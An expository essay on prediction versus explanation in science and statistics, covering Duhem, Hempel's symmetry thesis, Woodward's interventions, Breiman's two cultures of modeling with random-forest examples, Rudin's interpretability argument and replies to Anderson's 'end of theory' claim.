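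Huygens also provides one of the best counterexamples. A crystal of Iceland spar laid on a page shows two images of each line, and one of them moves when the crystal turns. Descartes's law covers only the image that stays still. Huygens derived the behavior of the moving image by supposing that light consists of waves and that two kinds spread through the crystal, one spherical and the other ellipsoidal. Duhem gave the wave hypothesis no credit for this. Gueguen and Psillos (2017), in *Anti-Scepticism and Epistemic Humility in Pierre Duhem's Philosophy of Science*, reply that ellipsoidal propagation would have made no sense without the wave hypothesis. They also worry that Duhem sorted theories after the fact, counting whatever survived as representation and the rest as explanation.

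Duhem's advice could have held physics back. In 1902 he complained that James Clerk Maxwell had added a new quantity, the displacement current, to the theory of electricity when no observation required it. Maxwell had arrived at it through a mechanical model of the ether, a medium that does not exist. But the new quantity implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through empty space, and Heinrich Hertz had produced such waves more than a decade before Duhem complained.

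The economist Milton Friedman made a similar case for his own field in 1953. Critics had objected that real business owners do not behave like the firms in economic theory, which calculate the exact output that maximizes profit. Friedman replied that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it was designed to explain, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. He gave the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by treating him as if he solved the equations for the balls' paths, although he does not. Friedman even thought that important theories must have unrealistic assumptions, because they explain a great deal while leaving out most of the detail.

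His physical example was the formula for falling bodies, $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $s$ is the distance fallen in feet, $t$ the time in seconds and $g$ about 32. The formula seems to assume a vacuum, but a ball dropped from a roof takes almost exactly the time it gives. A feather takes longer, and so does a ball dropped from an airplane. For a fall from 30,000 to 20,000 feet, the formula gives 25 seconds and a final speed of 800 feet per second. A real baseball would reach at most about a quarter of that speed and take at least twice as long.

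Friedman recognized that users of a formula must know where it works. He treated this knowledge as a part of the theory that people revise as they observe more errors. But for falling bodies, as for the barometer in the mountains, someone who knows the theory can calculate where the formula works before making any errors.

### Explanation as a late prediction

Many philosophers of the early twentieth century shared Duhem's suspicion that explanation belonged to metaphysics. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) made explanation respectable again in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* by treating it as a matter of logic. They began with the example of a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does.

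This explanation consists of conditions, such as the thermometer's being a glass tube partly full of mercury, and general laws, such as those for the expansion of glass and mercury. Write the conditions as $C_1, \dots, C_k$, the laws as $L_1, \dots, L_r$ and the statement of what happened as $E$. Then an explanation has the form

$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

where the sign before $E$ means that $E$ follows logically. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. $E$ must really follow, the deduction must need at least one law, the premises must be open to test, and they must be true.

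A scientist who makes the same deduction before she knows the outcome has made a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore saw no logical difference between explaining and predicting. This view, which became known as the symmetry thesis, holds that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that many everyday explanations could not have served as predictions, and they called such explanations incomplete. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tire blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

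### A flagpole and a disease

Suppose a 10-meter flagpole stands on level ground and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 10/tan 30°, or 17.3 meters long. This deduction meets all four requirements and explains the shadow's length. Someone who has measured the shadow but not the pole can reverse the calculation and correctly predict that the pole is 10 meters tall. That deduction also meets the requirements, but hardly anyone would accept that it explains the pole's height. The example, which Salmon credits to Sylvain Bromberger, refutes the claim that every prediction could serve as an explanation, but not the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction.

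The barometer is a counterexample to the same claim, and so are eclipses, since an astronomer can deduce the eclipse of 1999 from the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon in 2017. Salmon adds that a person who has eaten several tasteless figs from one tree can reasonably predict that the next will be tasteless, without knowing any law. In another of Salmon's examples, John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills for a year. It is a true law that no man who takes them becomes pregnant, and it correctly predicts that Jones will not, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't.

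In 1959 Michael Scriven attacked the claim that any event we can explain could also have been predicted. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, so doctors explain a case of paresis by the earlier infection. But only about a quarter of untreated patients develop it, so the best prediction for any one of them is that he will not. A doctor who made this prediction for 100 untreated patients would be wrong in about 25 cases, but she could still explain those cases by the earlier infection.

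As Salmon points out, this does not refute the 1948 model, which covers only strict deductions. If $E$ follows from the premises, anyone who had known them in time could have predicted it. The case does count against the broader version Hempel published from 1962 onward, in which statistical laws can explain an event by making it highly probable. Hempel answered that syphilis alone does not explain paresis. Whether it does depends on whom the patient is compared with. The infection explains why he has paresis when his healthy neighbor does not, but not why he has it when three other infected patients do not.

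Scriven also argued that evolutionary biologists explain existing species without being able to predict new ones. Douglas replies in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that evolutionary theory leads to many other predictions, such as which fossils will turn up in rocks of a certain age, and she considers these enough.

By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis, and many had also lost interest in prediction. Hempel cut a paragraph from the 1965 reprint of the 1948 paper in which he and Oppenheim had written that explanation matters because it helps people anticipate and control events. Douglas takes the cut as a sign of this declining interest, although the title essay of the same book, *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, still opens with both prediction and explanation as aims.

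### Babylonians and Ionians

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), Stephen Toulmin separated prediction from explanation more sharply than most philosophers. He contrasted the Babylonians, who forecast eclipses, with the Ionians, Greek thinkers of the sixth century BC on the coast of what is now Turkey. The Ionians forecast almost nothing, but they asked what the heavens were made of and how they worked. Anaximander took the Sun to be an opening in a great wheel of fire and thought that an eclipse occurred when the opening closed. Toulmin considered the Ionians closer to the spirit of science than the Babylonians. He regarded forecasting as a craft, or at best an application of science, and thought the real aim of science was to make sense of nature.

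The contrast is a good argument that forecasting and theorizing are different abilities, but a weaker one for preferring the Ionians. Anaximander's wheel was wrong, and he made no forecasts from which he could have discovered the error. A Babylonian astronomer with a faulty scheme would find out when an eclipse came in the wrong month. Greek astronomers became good at predicting the sky only later, when Hipparchus and others combined geometrical models with Babylonian eclipse records.

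### Whether success would be a miracle

In 1980, Bas van Fraassen revived much of Duhem's caution in a view he called constructive empiricism. Unlike many instrumentalists, he agreed that the claim that electrons exist is either true or false. But he thought a physicist could accept the theory of electrons without believing that claim. She would only have to believe that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning correct about everything observable, and commit to working with it.

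Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to neural networks in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*. They build a set of readable rules that matches a network's outputs in every case observed so far, and revise the rules whenever a new output conflicts with them. They do not claim that the rules describe what happens inside the network. Their standard is easier to meet than van Fraassen's, because his also covers observable events that nobody has observed yet.

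Realists believe that the best theories are at least roughly true about things we cannot observe. In 1975 Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version of their main argument, which is that the success of these theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. Bohr's prediction of the helium lines is a good example, because it is hard to see how he could have come so close if atoms had no electrons or nuclei. Successful predictions impressed Duhem too. He wrote that when a theory correctly predicts something new, physicists become more confident that the relations in it correspond to real relations among things. For this reason some commentators count him as a kind of realist.

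Van Fraassen replied that scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the remaining ones unsurprisingly predict well. This explains why the theories in use fit the results scientists used to select them, but not why some also fit results of an entirely new kind. Similarly, people selected for guessing ten coin tosses correctly would do no better than anyone else on the eleventh.

But predictive success does not guarantee truth either. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a theory of light as waves in an ether. Siméon Poisson deduced from it that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a round object's shadow. He thought this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Realists answer that Fresnel was wrong about the ether but right about the pattern of the waves. Duhem said something similar about refraction. Some successful predictors, such as the Saros, make no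 claims about hidden things.

### What would change under intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argued that explanation, in the central cases, differs from prediction in requiring knowledge of what an intervention would do. In his sense, an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ must set the value of $X$ in a way that overrides its usual causes. It must affect $Y$, if at all, only through $X$, and it must be independent of anything that affects $Y$ by another route. $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if some such intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ or its probability.

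This deals with the counterexamples. If someone saws two meters off the flagpole, the shadow shrinks to 13.9 meters. Although the equation gives either length from the other, shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end leaves the pole as tall as it was. Jones could stop taking the pills and would still not become pregnant. Penicillin given early enough would have prevented the patient's paresis, so his infection helps to explain the paresis even though most infected people never develop it.

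Some good explanations do not fit Woodward's account so easily. Douglas repeats Peter Lipton's example of many sticks tossed up and photographed in mid-air. More of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are more ways to be near the horizontal. About 71 percent of all directions in space are closer to horizontal than to vertical, and no intervention could change that. Woodward allowed for explanations of this kind but did not regard them as causal.

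People who act on a prediction may change the conditions that made it accurate. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that, over almost a century in Britain, wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Some economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In a 1967 lecture Milton Friedman warned that this would not last, because it depended on people being slow to expect inflation. Once they expected it, they would demand higher wages whatever the level of unemployment. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries, although oil prices were part of the cause.

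Friedman could consistently say that he had again judged a theory by its predictions. But he reached this prediction by asking why Phillips's curve had held, and what would happen to that reason once governments began to rely on the curve, rather than by extending the curve.

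## Breiman's two cultures of statistical modeling, 2001

Phillips chose the form of a curve and fitted it to his data, and some economists then treated the curve as a fact about the economy. Statisticians in other fields did much the same with their own equations. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) argued that statisticians trusted these equations too much and too rarely checked how well the equations predicted. Breiman, a Berkeley professor, had formed his views during thirteen years as a consultant, when clients paid him for answers that worked.

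Breiman pictured nature as a box. Input variables $x$, such as a patient's age and blood tests, go in on one side, and a response $y$, such as whether the patient survives, comes out on the other. People who analyze data want to predict $y$ from new values of $x$ and to learn something about how nature turns $x$ into $y$.

A statistician who uses a data model assumes that a stated random process is at work inside the box. A common choice is linear regression,

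$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_Mx_M + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. She estimates the coefficients $b$ from the data and reads each one as the effect of its variable. Someone who uses an algorithmic model treats the inside of the box as unknown. He looks for any function $f(x)$ that comes close to $y$, however complicated, and judges it by its error on a test set. Breiman guessed that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture and 2 percent to the algorithmic one.

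Breiman complained that data models give conclusions about the model, which hold for nature only if the model resembles it. At one university, a statistician regressed professors' salaries on their gender and measures of their academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination, though nobody had shown that salaries follow a linear equation. Standard tests might not have exposed a bad fit. When he simulated data with seven variables and a curved relationship, such tests did not reject the linear model until the curvature was extreme.

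### Ozone and chlorine

In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. Most of the ozone came from car exhaust, and traffic varied by only a few percent from one weekday to the next, so the differences between days had to come from the weather. Breiman had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. He fitted linear regressions to the first five years, removed the weaker variables, added squares and products of the rest, and tested the final model on the last two years. The model gave too many false alarms, and the project failed.

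The EPA also wanted a cheap way to tell whether a compound contains chlorine, as many toxic ones do. A laboratory can quickly measure a compound's mass spectrum, which records how often fragments of each weight appear when the molecule breaks up, but only a trained chemist could interpret it. Breiman had the spectra of 30,000 known compounds and set aside 5,000 for testing. Standard methods were hard to apply because the spectra differed in length. He therefore researched the signs of chlorine in a spectrum, turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and let a program arrange the most useful ones into a decision tree. The tree was right for 95 percent of the compounds with chlorine and 95 percent of those without.

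Breiman described the tree to a prominent statistician, who asked, "What's the model for the data?" Breiman had no such model, but the tree relied on a good deal of chemistry. Chlorine atoms, for example, come in two weights, 35 and 37, and the lighter kind is about three times as common. A fragment with one chlorine atom therefore produces two peaks, two units apart, with the heavier about a third as high. Breiman could make predictions without modeling how the data were generated partly because chemists had already told him which questions to ask.

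### How to grow a forest

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) gives an example with 812 very sick newborns at an African hospital, of whom 207, or 25.5 percent, died. Doctors had recorded 11 measurements for each baby, such as its weight. To build the tree, a program tries every threshold on every measurement and keeps the question that best separates the babies who died from those who lived. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups until the groups are very small or nearly uniform.

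To compare questions, the program can use the Gini impurity of a group, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share that died. In an invented example, 40 of 100 babies died, so the impurity is 0.48. One question splits them into 50 babies with 10 deaths and 50 with 30 deaths. These groups have impurities of 0.32 and 0.48, which average 0.40. Another question splits them into 20 babies who all died and 80 with 20 deaths. These groups have impurities of 0 and 0.375, which average 0.30 when weighted by size. The program chooses the second question because its average impurity is lower.

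Efron's tree divided the newborns into eight final groups. In the largest, 5 percent of the 412 babies died, and in another, all 41 died. To predict whether a new baby will survive, a doctor follows the tree's questions to one of the groups and expects death if that group's death rate was above 25.5 percent. Efron estimated the error by cross-validation, which means fitting the tree to nine tenths of the data, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. The estimated error rate was 18 percent.

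Single decision trees are unstable. Breiman found that removing 2 or 3 percent of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. He used this instability in the random forest, which combines many different trees. For each tree, the program draws as many cases as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37 percent do not appear. At each split, it considers only a few variables, also chosen at random. The forest's prediction is the one made by the most trees, out of several hundred.

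The benefit is easiest to calculate when the trees predict a number and the forest takes their average. If each of $B$ trees has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var(average)} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2$$

With 100 trees, the variance falls to about half that of a single tree if the correlation is 0.5, and to about a fifth if it is 0.2. Adding trees shrinks only the last term, so it helps to make the trees less alike by restricting the variables at each split. Large trees have low bias but high variance, and both add to the error in Shmueli's formula. For the newborns, however, the forest's error was 17 percent, barely lower than the single tree's.

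### Many models with the same error

Breiman used "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models often have about the same minimum error. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same death. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables from 30 for a regression, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1 percent of the best. As an illustration, Breiman wrote out three such equations, which would predict about equally well but differ on which variables matter. Together they use 14 different variables, only one of which appears in two equations, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

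Researchers now call the whole collection a Rashomon set. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines it as every model whose loss, a measure of its error, is within a chosen percentage of the lowest loss. In addition to his regression examples, Breiman fitted a small neural network to the same data 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

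He also thought that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. For a study of delays in criminal trials, he grew a decision tree and explained it to a group of Colorado judges. One of its questions was whether the case came from District N, where trials took longer. On his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Nobody could follow the votes of a hundred trees in this way. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F and an A+. These are some of his test errors:

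| Data | Single tree | Forest | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |

Statisticians had long tried to keep the number of variables small because of what the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Breiman replied that each variable may carry a little information, and that adding new variables, made by multiplying the original ones together, can even help. Thirty variables give about 40,000 products of up to four factors. Using products like these, a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, misclassified 4.1 percent of the handwritten digits in the table.

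Efron later showed how well random forests cope with many variables. He used data on the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. A forest fitted to 51 of the men misclassified only one of the other 51, and when he repeated the experiment with other random halves, it most often made two errors. A neural network with 780,736 parameters made seven or eight errors on the same test, so complexity alone did not guarantee accuracy.

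### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's most detailed example concerns 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Doctors had recorded 19 variables for each. Someone who predicted that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6 percent of the time. Breiman compared this baseline with a forest and with logistic regression, the standard data model in medicine for outcomes of this kind. It assumes that

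$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{19}x_{19}$$

where $p$ is the probability of death. He fitted each model 100 times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the patients to test it on. The logistic regression was wrong 17.4 percent of the time and the forest 12.3 percent, or about 27 and 19 patients out of 155.

He then looked for the variables that mattered most. For the logistic regression, he used the usual method of dividing each coefficient by its standard error, which ranked variables 7 and 11 highest. For the forest, he took the patients left out of each tree's training data, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and measured how much the errors increased. This method ranked variables 12 and 17 highest. He checked both results by fitting models with only the selected variables.

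| Model | Variables | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | none | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Forest | all 19 | 12.3% |
| Forest | 12 alone, or 17 alone | 14.3% |

The two variables that looked most important in the logistic regression predicted worse than no variables at all. Variable 12, which the forest had identified, did better alone in a logistic regression than all 19 variables together. Using both 12 and 17 in a forest was no better than using either alone, because they are highly correlated.

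Breiman identifies the variables only by number. In the public data file, number 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and number 17 is the level of albumin, a protein made in the liver. Albumin helps keep water in the blood vessels, so a failing liver tends to cause both low albumin and fluid in the abdomen. Breiman had therefore used the forest to find something medically real. But a doctor would need to understand the physiology to know that draining the fluid would not repair the liver.

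An earlier analysis of the same patients had selected variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the data, found that none of the four was selected in more than 60 percent of them, and concluded that nobody should take the list too seriously. Breiman thought this happened because variables 12 and 17 can stand in for each other, so a selection that includes one will usually leave out the other. One or the other was selected in seven of the ten resamples that Diaconis and Efron had printed. Efron replied that the figure across all 500 was 60 percent, hardly more than the 59 percent for variable 19 alone.

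### Accuracy as a route to information

Breiman named information as one of the two goals of statistics, and his advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why." He defended the claim that a predictor can be more accurate than the models experts write down, and he added that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the mechanism. He also said that he was not against data models as such. Readers sometimes take him to have said that science can do without knowing the mechanism, but it was the journalist Chris Anderson who said something like this, in 2008.

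The hepatitis example gives this addition only limited support, because the difference is about eight patients. There is also good reason to believe a weaker version, that a model predicting hardly better than the baseline should not convince anyone about causes.

However, the addition is doubtful as a general rule. Shmueli's formula implies that a model that omits a real cause can predict better than one that includes it. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, report that adding variables of pure noise to a forest can make it more accurate, especially when the data are already noisy. A statistical test will then correctly show that the noise improves the predictions, even though the noise is unrelated to the outcome. The Rashomon effect is also a problem for the rule, because accuracy cannot be used to choose between equally accurate models.

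In another example, Breiman made a simpler mistake about what his data recorded. He grew a random forest to predict which of 345 people had severe liver trouble, with an error of 28 percent, and reported that the severe cases fell into two distinct groups. The archive that distributes the data now warns that the column he was predicting does not record disease. The original researchers had added it to divide the people into a training set and a test set. The error rate did not reveal the mistake, because a forest can predict a column regardless of what it records.

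Later statisticians also criticized Breiman's measure of variable importance. Mentch and Hooker illustrate the problem using a study of when tree swallows migrate. Temperature depends strongly on the date, so shuffling the temperatures creates very warm days in December and chilly ones in August. The forest was not trained on such days, and its poor predictions for them make temperature look more important than it is. In general, shuffling exaggerates the importance of variables that are correlated with others, as variables 12 and 17 were.

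One remedy is to fit the forest again without the variable and see how much accuracy it loses. But this measures only what the variable adds to the others. For the hepatitis patients, dropping variable 12 would probably reduce accuracy very little, because the forest could use variable 17 instead, and someone could conclude that neither matters. Breiman knew this and admitted that "importance" had no satisfactory definition. In the swallow study, the researchers replaced each temperature with its difference from the average for that date and place, which removed most of the overlap. They then found strong evidence that temperature mattered in four of six wildlife refuges. They had looked for the effect because swallows eat flying insects, whose numbers depend on the weather.

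### Cox, Efron and changed conditions

The journal printed Breiman's paper with replies from four statisticians. David Cox, who had invented one of the data models Breiman criticized, disagreed most. He accepted that a black box may be best when new cases closely resemble old ones, as in flood forecasting. But people often want to predict what will happen under quite different conditions. Cox asked how the British epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop, and what would happen to cancer rates if American doctors used 10 percent fewer X-rays. Because the X-ray question is about an intervention, researchers cannot answer it with a test set if doctors have never made such a cut. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the process.

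Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and wrote "I agree." He accepted that when data are scarce and someone must still make a decision, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, common sense and knowledge of the subject. He disagreed with Cox about everything else, and complained that a book Cox had co-written analyzed four data sets without computing predictive accuracy for any of them. Still, Breiman had conceded a great deal, because many of the questions people want science to answer are about changed conditions.

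Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, extends Cox's point to cross-validation. Like any use of a test set, cross-validation assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones. Kass finds this assumption reasonable in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where lasting results are those that other people confirm with different instruments, experiments and sometimes species.

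Efron's 2001 reply was friendlier, although he wrote that the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning them, and that complicated methods are harder to criticize. He thought prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office needs only accurate predictions from a program that reads addresses, but most statistical surveys aim to identify causes.

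Breiman answered that a random forest has only one tuning parameter that matters. He replied to the charge of complexity that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists accept general relativity although its equations are harder than Newton's. The comparison is weak because physicists can state the assumptions of general relativity in a few lines and use them to explain why Newton's law fails for Mercury's orbit, while nobody can derive a similar explanation from the votes of a hundred trees.

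Nineteen years later, Efron distinguished the two cultures by whether they look for a surface underlying the data or just for good predictions. In traditional statistics, the data are points scattered by noise around a smooth surface, such as the one given by Newton's law that acceleration equals force divided by mass. The statistician tries to recover the surface because it should stay the same when the noise changes. Pure prediction algorithms skip this step. Efron called them a powerful addition to statistics that needed substantial development before scientists could use them routinely. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron*, saw more of a continuum between old and new methods.

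### Models of the mechanism

Breiman's division leaves out models that scientists derive from a theory of the process they are studying. Miller, Foti and Fox (2021) call these mechanistic models in *Breiman's two cultures*. A mechanistic model of an epidemic, for example, has equations for how infected people infect others and recover, whereas the equation in a linear regression is chosen for convenience.

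Their own example is forecasting blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, who inject insulin to lower it. They wanted to forecast how blood sugar would respond to different doses and meals, which is again a question about interventions. Both a standard data model and a neural network often predicted that blood sugar would rise sharply after a large dose of insulin, probably because patients inject insulin when they eat, so large doses in their records tend to come just before a rise. A patient who believed such a forecast could make a dangerous mistake.

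Scientists already had a simulator of how insulin, sugar and food interact in the body, but it was too rigid to match real patients' daily lives. Miller and colleagues therefore combined it with a neural network that adjusts the simulator's settings over time, while the simulator's equations determine the effects of insulin and food. They caution that such hybrids can still give misleading results. Another team had built a hybrid to estimate how much each public measure slowed COVID-19, and a later simulation study concluded that the model was too flexible to estimate the separate effects reliably.

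By then Breiman's practical advice was no longer shocking. Mentch and Hooker write that their students wonder why anyone found the essay controversial. Some statisticians thought the profession was still moving too slowly, and *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025) quotes Breiman in a call for faster change.

### Does accuracy require a black box?

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that the Occam dilemma was avoidable. He had built a scorecard, which adds up points for facts about a borrower, such as past late payments. It slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connections, and it beat the company's usual, smaller scorecard on test data from the same year and from each of the next three. Breiman called the company's method an exception. He also described a money manager who picked stocks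 with neural networks and kept clients happy by fitting simple trees to the networks' outputs to explain them.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Hoadley's result is typical of a large class of problems, and that the Rashomon effect explains why. When outcomes are noisy, a very flexible model fits the noise and does badly on new cases, so analysts have to use simpler models. Noise also makes it hard to tell good models apart, so many have about the same error. If there are many good models, and simple functions can approximate complicated ones closely enough, some of the good models are probably simple, and someone who wants a readable model can look for one of those.

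The argument depends on simple functions coming close enough, which is hard to check in advance, so Rudin also relies on experience. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from very messy records, some dating from the 1880s. No complex method beat logistic regression, and because the power company's engineers could read the logistic model, they found mistakes in the data that she could then fix.

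She thinks Breiman missed this because he compared black boxes with models that were too simple. In a linear model, a prisoner's risk of reoffending must change by the same amount with every year of age, but the actual risk falls and then levels off. The program Breiman used to grow trees chose one question at a time instead of searching for the best tree overall, which would have been impossible on a 1984 computer. Analysts can now often find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

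Breiman's own figures partly support Rudin. For the hepatitis patients, a forest that used only variable 12 had an error of 14.3 percent. That is three-quarters of the full forest's improvement over the baseline, and anyone can draw a function of one variable on paper. Compared with a single tree, a forest cut the error by only 4 percent for diabetes, where outcomes are noisy, but by 73 percent for printed letters, where they are not. Rudin also distinguishes noisy problems from noise-free ones. She agrees that enormous neural networks work best on problems like recognizing a chair in a picture, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair. So her argument does not cover much of what people now use neural networks for, including language and images.

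A readable model also does not necessarily explain what it predicts, as the sailor's rule about the barometer shows. Rudin gives the example that a person's past crimes can predict future crimes without causing them. She prefers to study causes without relying on any single model, for instance by comparing people who are almost identical except for the variable in question. This comparison works only if the data include every important way the people differ.

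Researchers can now measure the Rashomon effect. According to *VAR* (2025), they can list every near-optimal model of certain kinds, including decision trees, and see whether a variable matters in all of them or only in some. For large neural networks, they can at best take samples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfect explanation of one network describes an arbitrary member of a large set, since another training run might have produced an equally accurate network that works differently inside. It cites research in which a variable raised the prediction in one model and lowered it in another with nearly the same accuracy.

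## The "end of theory" claim of 2008 and the replies to it

Breiman recommended accurate prediction as a route to understanding. In June 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor in chief of the magazine *Wired*, argued that scientists could leave the understanding out. Anderson (2008), in *The End of Theory*, wrote that petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) were making the usual method of hypothesis, model and test obsolete. His argument runs roughly as follows:

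1. All scientific models are wrong, and scientists used them because nothing else seemed able to explain the world.
2. Scientists distrust a correlation because it could be a coincidence, so they look for the mechanism behind it before they draw conclusions.
3. With enough data, statistical algorithms find patterns that work without a model or a mechanism, as Google has shown.
4. Theories are meanwhile getting less useful. Physicists cannot afford the experiments that would test their latest ones, and the more biologists learn, the further they are from a model that explains it.

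He concluded that "correlation supersedes causation" and that science can advance without mechanistic explanation.

Google ranked web pages using statistics about the links that led to them, and its engineers did not need to know why one page was better than another. It also translated languages without "knowing" them. Anderson thought it could translate Klingon, the invented language of *Star Trek*, into Farsi as easily as French into German, given equal amounts of text. His main scientific example was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who began sequencing the DNA in samples of ocean water in 2003. When Venter found a sequence unlike any in the database, he counted it as a new species, and he found thousands of species this way. Anderson admitted that Venter could say almost nothing about what they looked like or how they lived, but thought Venter had advanced biology more than anyone else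 of his generation.

Both examples involve more theory than Anderson acknowledged. Counting links works only if people tend to link to pages they find useful. Once website owners learned that links mattered, some bought them or created empty pages that linked to their sites, and Google had to work out which links were fake. Venter could infer an unknown species from an unfamiliar sequence because biologists already knew that organisms inherit their DNA and that separate lineages slowly diverge.

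### What Norvig told the fact-checkers

The statistician George Box said that all models are wrong but some are useful. Anderson wrote that Peter Norvig, Google's research director, had updated this to "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them."

In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denies saying the sentence *Wired* attributed to him, which he calls "a silly statement" and disagrees with. The magazine's fact-checkers had sent him a similar sentence to confirm. He replied that he had quoted Box's own words and that his point was different. If a model is going to be wrong anyway, he argued, it may be better to let a computer learn one quickly from data than to have a person derive one laboriously. *Wired* then printed a sentence that contradicted his reply. When Norvig asked Anderson about the essay later that summer, Anderson said, "I was going for a reaction."

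Norvig still thought Anderson had noticed something important. A programmer can now build a spelling corrector from data without asking linguists for rules. But she has to assume, among other things, that small spelling errors are more common than large ones and that people will keep using each word about as often as they do now.

### The case for data

The best defense of Anderson's insight was *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by three Google researchers who did not think theory had ended. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira noted that an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They suspected that language would never have a theory as short as those in physics, and advised researchers to use as much data as possible instead. In 2006 Google had released counts of sequences of up to five words from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of errors, but a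 million times larger than the collection one of the three had used as a student.

Programs of that time predicted the next word by looking up what had followed the previous few. If "a cup of" occurs 1,000 times in the data and "tea" comes next in 300 of those cases, the probability of "tea" is 0.3. Translation programs used huge tables of phrases learned from texts that people had already translated. Programmers added general rules only where these did better than memorized phrases, as with dates. Simple models with a lot of data regularly beat elaborate models with less. More data also helped a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which worked badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions.

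Halevy and colleagues also attributed the success of machine translation to the many examples available. People translate documents every day for their own purposes, which produces a large supply of texts paired with correct translations. Few people have reason to label the parts of speech in a sentence, so researchers have to pay experts to do it.

Google began replacing its phrase tables with neural networks in 2016. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, now translate, answer questions and write computer programs without being given a grammar. Their success supports what Halevy and colleagues said in 2009 about the value of data, but not their advice on how to use it. They had recommended counting words and phrases, and warned that abstract representations with no counterpart in language are hard to learn and tend to lose information. Neural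 networks use this kind of representation, storing each word as a long list of numbers.

Memorizing phrases has a limit, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ sequences of five words and a trillion-word collection contains at most 10¹² of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but a network can often handle the many that make sense, because it treats similar words similarly. Better models and faster computers therefore mattered as well as data. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) credits all three for the progress in computer vision.

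### No learning without assumptions

Fernando Pereira, one of the three Google authors, called Anderson's essay "deeply confused" on his blog, Earning My Turns. The methods Anderson admired in biology depend on statistical models of the genome and of evolution. Without well-chosen constraints from scientific theories, Pereira wrote, an algorithm will just memorize the data.

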